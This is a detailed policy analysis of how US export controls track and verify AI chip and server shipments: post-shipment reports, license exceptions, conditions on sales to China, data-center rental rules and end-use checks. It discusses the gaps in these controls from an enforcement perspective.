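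The rule on upgrades is also ambiguous. It covers goods used to enhance a computer already in Tier 3 "where the 'Adjusted Peak Performance' ('APP') is greater" than the threshold, but it is unclear whether this means the APP of the new part or of the whole machine. Suppose a firm in Mumbai has a server with three H200s, at about 60 WT, and orders a fourth from California. The new chip has an APP of only about 20 WT, but adding it raises the server's to about 80. Measuring the whole machine makes more sense, because otherwise a buyer could build a fast computer from parts without any report. Loose chips for a new server still seem to fall outside the duty, since they are neither a computer nor an upgrade to one.

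It is also unclear whether an exporter must report a shipment made without a license. The report must include a license number, and 2004 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security described the duty as applying to exports under license. But the paragraph that creates the duty does not limit it to licensed exports. Read literally, it would require an exporter using a license exception to file a report, even though the exporter would have no license number to include.

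### What the exporter sends to BIS

The exporter reports its own name, address and telephone number, the license number and the date of export. It names the carrier and gives the number of the air waybill or bill of lading, which identifies the cargo. It gives the end user's name, address and telephone number and a person to contact there. It also describes the goods and lists the quantities by model number, serial number and APP.

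For exports to China, the exporter also reports the number of the End-User Certificate and identifies the transaction it belongs to. The Chinese government issues this certificate for a particular purchase, and the 1998 arrangement on visits made it a condition for checking computers in China. According to the 2004 guidance, the government did not issue certificates for companies that were not Chinese legal entities, and BIS told exporters to submit form BIS-711, a statement from the buyer, instead. An exporter selling to a foreign company's office in Shanghai might therefore have had no certificate number to report.

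The exporter does not have to report some facts that would help an investigator, such as the price, the name of any distributor between it and the end user, and what the end user will do with the server. The 1998 Act requires Commerce to tell Congress the intended use of each computer, so BIS must get that information elsewhere, presumably from the license application. The exporter must give the end user's address, but the section does not require it to be the data center's address, so the exporter could give the address of a company's office in central Mumbai when the servers are in another city.

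The requirement to list serial numbers also leaves room for evasion. Since the exported item is a server, an exporter could reasonably list only the serial number on its case, even though each H200 inside has its own, which software can read. If the buyer removed all eight chips and sold them, an inspector who compared the case with the report would still find that the serial numbers matched.

The report is due at the end of the month after export, so an exporter that ships a server on July 1 has until August 31, or 61 days, to report it. The shortest period is 28 days, for a shipment on January 31 outside a leap year. A server shipped by air on July 1 could arrive within a few days, so the buyer could have it for about eight weeks, and perhaps resell it, before the exporter had to give BIS the serial number.

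By signing and dating the certification, the exporter in practice vouches, to the best of its knowledge, for the machine's identity, the shipment details and the buyer's name. The EAR define knowledge broadly, so that qualification would give little protection to an exporter that ignored obvious signs of a false buyer. The exporter does not have to show that the server arrived or obtain a delivery receipt, a photograph of the installed machine or a signature from the end user. If the server traveled by sea, the exporter could file a complete and truthful report while the server was still on the ship.

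The 2001 rule kept the original official estimate of 15 minutes for each report, compared with 40 minutes for an electronic license application and 45 for a paper one. The 15-minute figure is an average that also covered advance notices, which BIS no longer requires. Reporting a shipment of several hundred servers would take longer if an employee had to collect the serial numbers by hand, but a company that already tracks its stock by serial number could copy the list from its database.

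Exporters must send the reports by courier to BIS's High Performance Computer Team in Room 4065 of the Commerce Department. The team belongs to the Office of Enforcement Analysis, so the reports reach people whose job includes looking for violations. § 743.2 does not require a data file or any standard format, so if a report arrives on paper, someone has to scan or type the serial numbers before anyone can search for them.

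The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Special Reporting and Notification* describes other duties in the same part of the EAR that are more convenient for exporters. Companies that export more than 100 thermal imaging cameras at a time to certain countries without a license must email BIS a report every six months, including any serial numbers. BIS takes the data for its international reports on conventional arms from export declarations, so exporters don't have to file a separate report. It could not simply do the same for computers, because the declarations normally lack the serial numbers.

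### The export declaration

The exporter or its agent files the declaration, called Electronic Export Information, before the server leaves the country. They file it through the Automated Export System, the government's online system for export data. The filing is normally due at least two hours before departure for air cargo and at least 24 hours before loading for sea cargo. Low-value shipments are often exempt, but a server with eight advanced AI chips costs far too much to qualify for that exemption.

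The filer identifies the exporter, the ultimate consignee, any intermediate consignee and the country of destination. It describes the goods and gives their quantity, value and ECCN, along with the license number or a code for the license exception. It also states whether the consignee will use the goods directly, resell them or do something else. Unlike § 743.2, this duty covers B300 servers as well as H200 servers, and shipments to Malaysia as well as India.

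For a licensed computer, BIS has most of the facts about the shipment before the post-shipment report is due. The exporter later adds the serial number, the APP, a contact at the end user and, for China, the certificate number. The serial number matters most for detecting diversion, because without it an inspector can confirm that the buyer has a server of the right model but not that it is the one the exporter sent.

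### The records an exporter must keep

Part 762 covers far more transactions than § 743.2. Anyone subject to US jurisdiction who takes part in an export under the EAR, including freight forwarders acting as agents, must keep the related records. These include contracts, invoices, financial records, correspondence, notes and shipping documents. An exporter that filed a post-shipment report must also keep a copy. Part 762 requires companies to keep whatever records the sale produced, but it does not require them to record the serial number of every chip. Most makers have commercial reasons to do so, such as honoring warranties and handling returns.

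The exporter must keep the records for five years after the export, any reexport, transshipment or diversion it knows of, or any other end to the transaction, whichever is latest. If the California company ships a server on July 1, 2026, it must keep the file until at least July 1, 2031. If it learns that the buyer sent the server to another country in March 2029, the period runs to March 2034. If the government asks for a record during this period, the company may not destroy it without written permission, even after the period ends.

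Officials from BIS, customs and other federal agencies may inspect and copy the records. BIS first asks a company in the United States to cooperate. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. People abroad who have to keep records under the EAR or a license must also produce them on request, including to staff at a US embassy. This requirement is much harder to enforce. For example, a shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have no assets in the United States and no reason to answer, and it may have closed before officials request its records.

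| | Export declaration | Post-shipment report | Exporter's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Nearly all servers of this value exported from the United States | Computers above 70 WT exported to Tier 3 | Transactions under the EAR |
| Reaches the government | Before departure | By a deadline 28 to 61 days after export | When an official asks |
| Serial numbers | Normally no | Yes | Usually, for business reasons |
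| Buyers and recipients named | Consignees | End user | All that the exporter dealt with |
| Price | Yes | No | Yes |

### How investigators could match serial numbers

Suppose the server that an informant photographs in Shenzhen has H200 chips. A BIS analyst who finds its serial number in a post-shipment report learns which company exported the server, when, under which license and to whom. The analyst can use the license and waybill numbers to find the export declaration, which names any intermediate consignee and gives the declared value. BIS can then ask the exporter for its contracts and emails, which may show who negotiated the sale, who paid and whether anyone at the company raised doubts about the buyer.

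That search would show that the server had moved, but not who had moved it. If the report named a buyer in Mumbai, the buyer might have been a front, resold the server or lost it to theft. The report would give investigators a starting point, but they would still have to trace what happened next through shipping records abroad, bank transfers and witnesses.

Before a visit, BIS can also give an official the list of serial numbers that should be at the site, to check against the machines there. Analysts could look for serial numbers that appear in two reports, which might reveal that a server had returned to the United States and been exported again to a different buyer. They could also compare the reports with serial numbers in repair requests, if the maker shared them. A request from a city where no exporter had reported a sale would be worth following up, although it might have an innocent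 explanation, such as a repair shop that collects machines from several countries.

For AI servers, the first step will often fail. There may be no post-shipment report on the machine in Shenzhen if it has B300 chips, if it first went to Malaysia, or if a factory in Taiwan shipped it. The investigators would then have to start with the maker, whose sales records probably cover far more machines than BIS's reports do. This takes longer, because they must identify the maker and request its records, and it works only if the maker kept track of the server after selling it to a distributor.

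Smugglers can also prevent a match by removing or replacing the label on the case, or by moving the chips to another server. The serial numbers stored in the chips are harder to alter, but to use them, investigators must be able to run software on the machine and have a record of which chip went to which customer. BIS may lack that record even for a server that the exporter reported correctly, because reporting the number on the case plausibly satisfies § 743.2.

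The evidence that officials match serial numbers comes mainly from the early years of the reporting duty, when the Bureau of Export Administration required exporters to report the numbers and its inspection teams had instructions to record them on site. The government evidently planned to compare the two sets of numbers, but how often a comparison revealed a diversion is unknown, and Commerce's case database at the time could not have been used to find out.

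## How license exceptions and license conditions apply to AI chips

Whether an exporter uses a license, a license exception or neither affects how much BIS learns about the buyer before shipment and whether anyone has to report to BIS afterwards. A licensed sale starts with an application that officials can question or refuse. Under most exceptions, BIS may first learn of the buyer from the export declaration, a few hours before the aircraft leaves.

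### License Exception APP and the missing license number

License Exception APP covers computers classified under ECCN 4A003. Under § 740.7 of the EAR, a company can use it to send computers of any speed to Computer Tier 1 destinations, but not to Tier 3 destinations. Speed limits remain only for technology and source code. For example, a company in California can share technology for designing computers of up to 50 WT with a Vietnamese engineer on its staff. The limit for a Brazilian engineer is 175 WT.

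License Exception APP has a ceiling of zero for Tier 3 hardware, while the reporting duty starts at 70 WT. ECCN 4A003.b also starts at 70 WT, so a faster computer needs another authorization, and a slower one is outside that entry and generally does not need the exception. An exporter therefore never has to file a post-shipment report on a computer sent under APP, because the exception applies to Tier 1 and the reporting duty to Tier 3.

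The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743* requires exporters to file a separate report twice a year on goods sent under several license exceptions, including APP, if the goods are on the EAR's Sensitive List. Exports to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, such as India, are exempt. Each entry gives the ECCN, the number of units and the destination country, but not the buyer.

It is unclear whether exporters must file a post-shipment report, which asks for a license number, when a shipment needs no license. This affects some AI servers. Suppose a company in Mumbai with no Chinese parent buys a server with eight H200s. If the exporter classifies the server under 5A992.z, it can generally be exported to India without a license. If the exporter reports the shipment anyway, BIS will have the buyer's name and the serial number but no license application, so no official will have vetted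 the buyer or asked what the server was for.

If the reporting duty is limited to licensed exports, the reports will cover only buyers BIS has already approved, the group on which it needs reports least. BIS could settle whether the duty extends to exports made under license exceptions by letting exporters enter an exception code, as they already do on the export declaration.

### Which exceptions an AI chip can use

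Some AI servers fall under 4A003.z, a subheading for computers that also meet the AI chip limits. Exporters cannot use License Exception APP for these servers, because section 740.2 limits restricted AI chips, and machines containing them, to the license exceptions it names. In one amendment, the Bureau of Industry and Security added License Exception ACA (Advanced Computing Authorized) to that list, which already included the exception for replacement parts. The amendment also clarified that the limit applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever those companies are located.

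License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) allows some sales to those companies and destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 text excludes any item that meets the main threshold in 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centers. That rules out the H200 and the B300. A gaming graphics card can qualify, even with a TPP above 4,800.

Under NAC, the seller must notify BIS 25 days before shipping, so that officials can clear the sale or demand a license application. ACA covers similar goods for countries in Country Group D:1 or D:4 that are not also in D:5, and it requires no notice. The NAC notice resembles the one Congress created for computers in 1997, except that officials then had only ten days to object. The NAC notice gives officials a chance to stop a suspicious sale, but no information about where a card goes after delivery.

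### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made license exceptions far more important. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule imposed a worldwide license requirement for the main AI chips but created several exceptions and other routes for sales with a low risk of diversion.

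One exception would have let each recipient outside Country Group D:5 and Macau receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, equal to about 1,700 H200s. Such a limit is hard to enforce using one seller's records, because a company in California knows what it has sold to a firm in Malaysia but not what a distributor in Singapore has sold to the same firm. Enforcement would have required honest declarations from buyers or a BIS office that added up all the sellers' figures. Even accurate totals for each recipient would not have exposed a smuggler who set up ten companies and used their combined allowances to collect about 17,000 H200s a year.

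Companies using the exceptions would also have had to keep the usual records. But the rule's reporting and recordkeeping terms were never tested, because BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and US partners and allies, as Morrison Foerster recounts.

BIS kept License Exception ACM when it formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. Regular chip counts under that exception could reveal a theft from a packaging plant without a government visit, but not a resale by the Malaysian data center.

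### The conditions for selling H200s to China

In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews license applications to export the H200 and comparable chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would deny them. Under the new rule, published in the Federal Register on January 15, BIS and other agencies consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets a series of conditions, though they can still refuse it.

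To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its maker must also have been selling it in the United States when the rule was published. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B300's TPP alone disqualifies it.

Only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau qualify. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped from a third country and for chips bound for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. A server built in Taiwan would therefore have to pass through the United States on its way to Shanghai. Because of that detour, the exporter of an eight-chip H200 server must file a post-shipment report. The report is probably most useful for AI hardware on this route, although it would still miss loose chips that a Chinese manufacturer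 installs in its own servers.

The exporter must support its application with certifications and data.

| Condition | What BIS receives before shipment | What happens after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chip within the performance limits | Specifications and a US laboratory's certificate | No repeat test |
| Volume cap of 50 percent | Figures for US and Chinese shipments | New figures with the next application |
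| No delay to US orders or loss of factory capacity for US users | Certification and supporting data | No scheduled check |
| No military or other barred users, including remote ones | Exporter's confirmation | No scheduled check |
| Customer screening | Description of the buyer's procedures | No scheduled check |
| Disclosure of remote users | List of intended users from eight countries | No duty to update the list |
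| Limits on sharing trained models | Confirmation that the buyer will comply | No scheduled check |
| Physical security | Description of the buyer's measures | No scheduled check |

BIS calculates the volume cap separately for each product. The total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP that customers in the United States have received for domestic use between the product's launch and the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s by then, Chinese buyers could receive up to 500,000. The cap limits China's supply relative to America's, but it does not keep a particular chip in the data center named on the license.

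The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks whether the chips perform as the application describes, and it can choose its own sample from each batch. This guards against an exporter passing off a faster chip as an H200. Every shipment must go through this review, so it would be a convenient point to record each chip's serial number, but the rule doesn't require that.

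The conditions on remote use are more relevant to diversion. A Chinese data center company that rents out computing time must describe how it screens customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The data center may not give barred users access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them. It also may not transfer model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to users not listed on the license unless BIS agrees.

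All of these are promises about future conduct, and BIS has to judge them from documents written before the chips arrive. A data center could submit an accurate customer list in March and take on a military contractor in June. Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it considers appropriate. That wording would allow visits, requests for customer records or checks of usage logs, but it sets no schedule and doesn't require the data center to report new customers. BIS can add such requirements to an individual license.

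BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which looks low for one that includes shipment statistics, a screening policy and a customer list.

### Safeguard plans and approved buyers

An older condition applies to high-performance computers. A company that seeks a license to send one to a Tier 3 country must attach a security safeguard plan signed by the end user, according to the August 2026 text of the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations. The requirement also covers reexports, in-country transfers and parts for upgrading existing computers. Unlike § 743.2, it could therefore apply to a licensed server shipped straight from Taiwan to a Tier 3 country.

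Unlike the post-shipment report, the plan gives BIS a written commitment from the company that will have the machine. The plan could include access logs and short-notice inspections, but such commitments are useful only if someone later follows up on them. Commerce was not doing so when GAO asked in 1998.

The text also appears out of date. It cites § 740.7(c)(1) for the list of Tier 3 countries, but that paragraph now lists Tier 1. The text was written for fast scientific computers, so it probably does not cover a B300 server, which has an APP of only 3 WT.

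Some buyers can obtain approval in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long run a validated end user program, in which it vets a foreign company once and exporters can then ship specified goods to that company without a separate license each time. In 2024, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended the program to data centers, with the stated aim of supporting AI development abroad while limiting the risk to national security. Companies in the program must accept on-site reviews by US officials. This helps verification because BIS secures access before it has any reason to suspect the buyer, and a company that refuses a review risks losing its status.

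Exporters have to report twice a year on some shipments to validated end users, but only shipments of Sensitive List goods, and the reports contain the same few details as those under License Exception APP. For a data center with thousands of chips, the on-site review matters much more than that report.

By July 2026, the EAR also included a list of approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates, which is in Computer Tier 3. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* is headed as a list of approved consignees and end users for advanced computing items, License Exception STA, or both. If approval removes the need for a license, exporters will again have to decide whether to report an H200 server without a license number.

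### Reports from chip factories

Diversion can begin before a chip is finished. Most AI chip designers hire a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. A front company could pose as an ordinary designer, order a powerful chip for a prohibited Chinese user and understate the chip's performance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2025 that foundries could not reliably detect when a customer's chip exceeded the AI threshold. BIS had already warned them to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but some chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the threshold. A customer could order a chip just below the warning level and have another company package it into a faster product. Contracts may also forbid the foundry to examine the design files that would show what a chip can do.

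The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless specified evidence shows otherwise, for example that the designer is on BIS's approved list. For other designers with authorized status, the foundry must vet the customer and report to BIS every quarter. Under § 743.9, the report includes the designer's name, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity sold. The foundry also attaches a completed form about the customer.

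These reports are due 30 days after each quarter ends. If a foundry delivers chips on February 1, it has until May 30 to report them, nearly four months later. Foundries can leave out authorized designers that are also on the approved list, such as Nvidia, so the reports don't help trace Nvidia's chips. The reports target newer customers, whom BIS considers a greater risk. An analyst could use them to spot a little-known designer ordering far more chips than its business could need, but they don't include serial numbers or show which data center the chips end up in.

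### Licenses for five more countries

Before the November 2026 rule, the California company could generally send AI servers to a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent without asking BIS. Since November 19, it has needed a license to send any AI chip to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies for the exclusion for American companies. The rule also covers reexports and transfers within those countries, so the distributor in Singapore needs permission to pass the server on.

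The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it listed possible responses, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. This puts pressure on governments such as Malaysia's to police companies that US officials cannot easily reach.

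A license requirement helps verification mainly before shipment, when BIS can ask who owns the Malaysian firm, whether it has a building and enough electricity, and who its customers are. BIS can refuse the sale, or grant a license on condition that the firm reports on the chips later. But § 743.2 still doesn't require the exporter to report a sale to Malaysia.

Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this license if the seller meets reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster explains that the exclusion can be based on either the ultimate consignee or the end user. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS to approve a license, which a local competitor would need.

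The exclusion makes some sense as a way to limit diversion, because an American parent has assets and records that US courts can reach and probably has more to lose than a recently formed reseller. But it also gives smugglers a new reason to pose as American companies, so BIS needs to be able to check the claimed parent.

The value of the reports also depends on where a shipment starts. When a server leaves California, BIS already has the export declaration, so it would gain most from serial numbers and the data center's exact address. When a server leaves Taiwan, there is no US export declaration, so even a short report with the buyer's name and the quantity would give BIS new information.

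### When a data center rents chips to Chinese companies

The same rule requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that AI chips will go into a data center supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. This applies even if the data center is in Germany or Japan. It takes 758 H200s to exceed the limit, but only 223 of the faster B300s, which would fit in 28 eight-chip servers.

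The duty continues after delivery. Suppose the Malaysian data center starts with local customers and later rents 300 B300s to a Chinese AI company. Its owner or operator would then need a license for the change of use, even if it had bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter. Data centers that were already supplying this much computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

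BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for their users. It does not regard them as the same kind of threat. An outsider might struggle to tell whether rented chips were running a recommender system or training a language model, so in practice the exemption will depend heavily on what customers declare and what operators can see of their work.

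Companies can also get around the threshold. TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, and the limit as the law firms describe it does not depend on how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rented 800 H200s for a week would exceed it, but one that rented 750 for a year would not, even though it could do almost fifty times as much computing. Operators must count data centers together if they share work and data over a network as a single system, and count other sites separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to keep Chinese customers' computing apart from everyone else's.

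Law firms describe the limit differently. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. Without a license, a data center could serve ten Chinese companies with 500 H200s each if the limit applies to each customer, but only two if it applies to all of them combined.

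Only the data center's operator, and perhaps its cloud provider, is well placed to notice a breach. BIS expects operators to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A Chinese company could rent chips through a front company in Singapore, just as it could buy them through one, and renting involves no shipment for customs officers to inspect.

### Objections to the November rule

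Lawyers have objected mainly to how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its past policy. In the rule, BIS calls the control on data centers "a logical extension of existing controls", since companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau already needed a license to receive the chips. The law firm Wiley Rein points out that BIS had taken a different position on remote access. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The firm concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from renting computing power to customers in places where the hardware would have needed a license.

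BIS has the better argument on policy. A Chinese company that rents a thousand H200s in Malaysia can train much the same model as one that smuggles them to Shenzhen, so controlling only the hardware leaves an obvious way around the rules. But BIS's reading of the earlier law is hard to reconcile with the two opinions. Congress also seems to have seen a gap in that law. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026. Much of the renting before November 2026 may therefore have been lawful.

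The rule took effect before companies could comment on it, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster says industry should comment in particular on the threshold and the method for adding up data centers. Companies must examine customers' ownership more closely. The usual allowance for minor US content does not apply, so companies cannot avoid the control by building a small amount of American technology into a foreign product.

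Singapore's digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement the day after the announcement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The five governments have grounds to complain, because the rule singles them out and spares American companies operating in the same places. Still, it is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years. BIS disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, but BIS will have to process the new applications and decide which buyers to check.

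### The routes compared

The table shows what each route requires when the buyer is not on a US blacklist and, if outside China, has no parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Exporters keep the usual records for five years on every route, and US officials can ask to visit any buyer.

| Route | License needed? | Report | Special record | Provision for a later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server from the US to China | Yes, case by case | Post-shipment report with serial number | Screening policy and remote user list | BIS "will routinely confirm" certifications |
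| H200 server from the US to India under 5A992.z | Generally no | Post-shipment report, if § 743.2 covers unlicensed exports | None | None specific |
| AI server to a local buyer in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 | Only if the license requires one | License application | Depends on the license |
| AI server to a US-owned buyer in Malaysia | No, if the seller reports | Report under the November rule | Evidence of the US parent | None specific |
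| AI server to Germany | No | None | None | None specific |
| Computer without AI chips to Brazil under APP | No | Twice a year, if on the Sensitive List | None | None specific |
| Gaming card to China under NAC | No, if BIS does not object | Notice 25 days before shipment | Copy of the notice | None specific |
| AI chips between factories under ACM | No | None routinely | Count at least every six months | Company's own counts |
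| Shipment to a validated data center | No separate license | Twice a year, if on the Sensitive List | Company's application for approval | On-site reviews |
| Chips from a foundry to an authorized designer | Depends on chip and destination | Quarterly, unless the designer is also approved | Customer vetting form | None specific |
| Data center supplying over 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Yes, even if the use starts later | Only if the license requires one | Customer ownership checks | Depends on the license |

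## How government officers check a computer after delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Of these, 54 took place before a licensing decision. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, or visits after delivery.

Much of the public information about these checks comes from the Commerce Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes each step and examines how BIS handled 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

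### One check from start to finish

When a server from California arrives at a data center in Malaysia, an officer will visit only if one of BIS's export compliance specialists picks that shipment out of millions of records. Eight specialists selected the checks that the auditors studied. Specialists search export declarations, licensing records and intelligence reports, and are supposed to follow an annual strategy that prioritizes high-risk goods, emerging technologies and regions of concern. They can choose goods exported with or without a license. A server shipped directly from Taiwan, with no US export declaration, is harder to find this way.

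The specialist then asks the exporter or freight company for documents. If these resolve the doubt, BIS generally makes no visit, according to Commerce OIG's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020). Otherwise the specialist tries to collect documents such as the license and its conditions, the export declaration, the waybill, an invoice or purchase order, and a description or picture of the goods. The auditors' examples don't include serial numbers, and BIS doesn't require specialists to obtain any of these documents. The Malaysian server has no post-shipment report that would give its serial number, so the specialist has to remember to ask for it.

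Export control officers made about 88 percent of the visits in fiscal year 2025. Pairs of US-based special agents also make visits under BIS's Sentinel Program, and commercial officers at US embassies make some too. Commercial officers' main job is to promote American exports, so they may have less practice spotting front companies and be more reluctant to offend local customers.

None of these officials can compel a data center to let them in. BIS tells the host government, the company or both that a check is coming, and the visiting official arranges it with the US embassy and the local authorities. The notice gives a data center time to find its records, but one that has diverted a server can also use that time to borrow a similar server or bring the original back.

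On site, the officer checks that the buyer can account for the goods and is complying with any license conditions. For a server, the officer would find the right rack, read the serial number, and ask who owns the data center and who its customers are. The officer collects evidence, writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist should enter the result in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

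| Rating | What it means | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer has the goods and is following the rules | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Add the buyer to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Add the buyer to the watch list and consider nominating it to the Unverified List |

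The last two ratings overlap. The officer should recommend "unfavorable" if the Malaysian firm admits that it sold the server to a broker, but the result may be "unverified" if the firm cannot explain where the server went. The "unverified" rating also covers goods whose fate the officer cannot determine and companies that the officer cannot find, so some of the best evidence of a front company is filed under a label that sounds like missing paperwork.

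### What a bad result costs the buyer

The internal watch list flags a company for closer screening if a license application names it, and BIS can then refuse the application. The list is much less useful when a sale needs no license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) introduced the public Unverified List as a warning to exporters, explaining that a failed attempt to visit a buyer raised questions about whether the buyer was suitable. Listing now has legal effects as well, though a listed buyer can still receive goods. Exporters cannot use license exceptions for sales to a listed buyer, and they must obtain a written statement from it before selling it anything subject to the EAR, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

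The Entity List is much harsher, because exporters need a license to send a listed company anything its entry covers, and they often have little hope of getting one. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide together who goes on it. In a 2008 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave examples of conduct that could put a party on the list, including refusing access for a check and giving false information about the goods.

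BIS often failed to follow up. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks in the Russia and Belarus audit had no investigative lead. BIS took more than a year to put the buyer on the watch list in 23 of the 94 unverified cases, and it never did in another 15. It added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them. One company that was supposed to have received goods in Hong Kong did not respond to BIS and had no premises there. The officer recommended the Unverified List, but nobody nominated the company, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. BIS put parties from only eight of the 94 cases on that list.

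Investigative leads may also have to wait. Export enforcement agents had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025).

### The 60-day policy

Before October 2022, the rules dealt poorly with buyers whose governments would not let US officers visit. On October 7, 2022, the day it introduced the AI chip controls, BIS set deadlines for these checks. If BIS cannot carry out a check within 60 days of requesting it, it starts the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List. If the host government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List.

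A company could therefore be added to the Entity List a little over four months after a request, even if it had refused nothing. BIS acknowledged in the rule that companies could be listed because of circumstances outside their control. The policy is harsh on willing buyers, but it gives them a reason to press their governments for access, which BIS cannot do nearly as well from Washington. Listed companies may also struggle to fix the problem because, as Akin Gump pointed out, the policy does not explain how they will learn whether they were listed because of their government or for some other reason.

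BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day, including the memory chip maker YMTC, according to *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) from the trade news service Export Compliance Daily. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately.

### Access in China

China had been the hardest country for these visits since the 1990s. In April 2004, the US and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on a procedure for the visits and a way to discuss disputes, according to the US fact sheet *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004). That October, Commerce Under Secretary Kenneth Juster told reporters that the visits had become more routine (USINFO, *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004).

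The understanding did not solve the problem. Two years after signing it, in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), both governments still called its "full implementation" essential, which suggests that they had not achieved it. Commerce's inspector general also found that the check programs in China and Hong Kong needed improvement, according to an interagency review from the Department of Defense.

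Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, said that China had not allowed an end-use check for more than two years before the October 2022 Unverified List policy. In the year after the policy, BIS completed over 130 checks there, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). By mid-December 2022, BIS had already taken 26 Chinese parties off the list after confirming that they were genuine, according to a rule summarized in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security December 16, 2022* (2022).

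BIS credited the threat of listing, and the timing supports that explanation. The most obvious rival explanation is China's pandemic restrictions, which could account for much of the long gap and for some of the increase in 2023, after China reopened its borders. But the visits that cleared companies by mid-December must have taken place mostly while those restrictions were still in force. Diplomacy may have helped too, since the American and Chinese presidents met in November 2022 and both governments wanted calmer relations. The new chip controls, which began on the same day as the policy, may also have made Chinese companies more anxious to keep their remaining access to American technology.

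Russia faced the same deadlines but still did not allow the checks. In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because their government had prevented checks, and it eventually did the same with every other Russian company on the Unverified List. These companies had little left to lose, since the United States was already refusing to license most controlled goods for Russia. The threat of listing probably did get China to allow checks again, but it should work best on established companies that want to keep buying from the United States, because a shell company set up for a single order of AI servers can close.

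More visits do not necessarily mean that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is catching more diversion. Chinese officials have good reason to arrange visits to companies they expect to pass, because a successful check gets a company off the list. BIS called this a "concrete benefit" in a statement when it removed 33 parties in August 2023. Even many successful checks at such companies would reveal little about a data center that officials did not want anyone to see.

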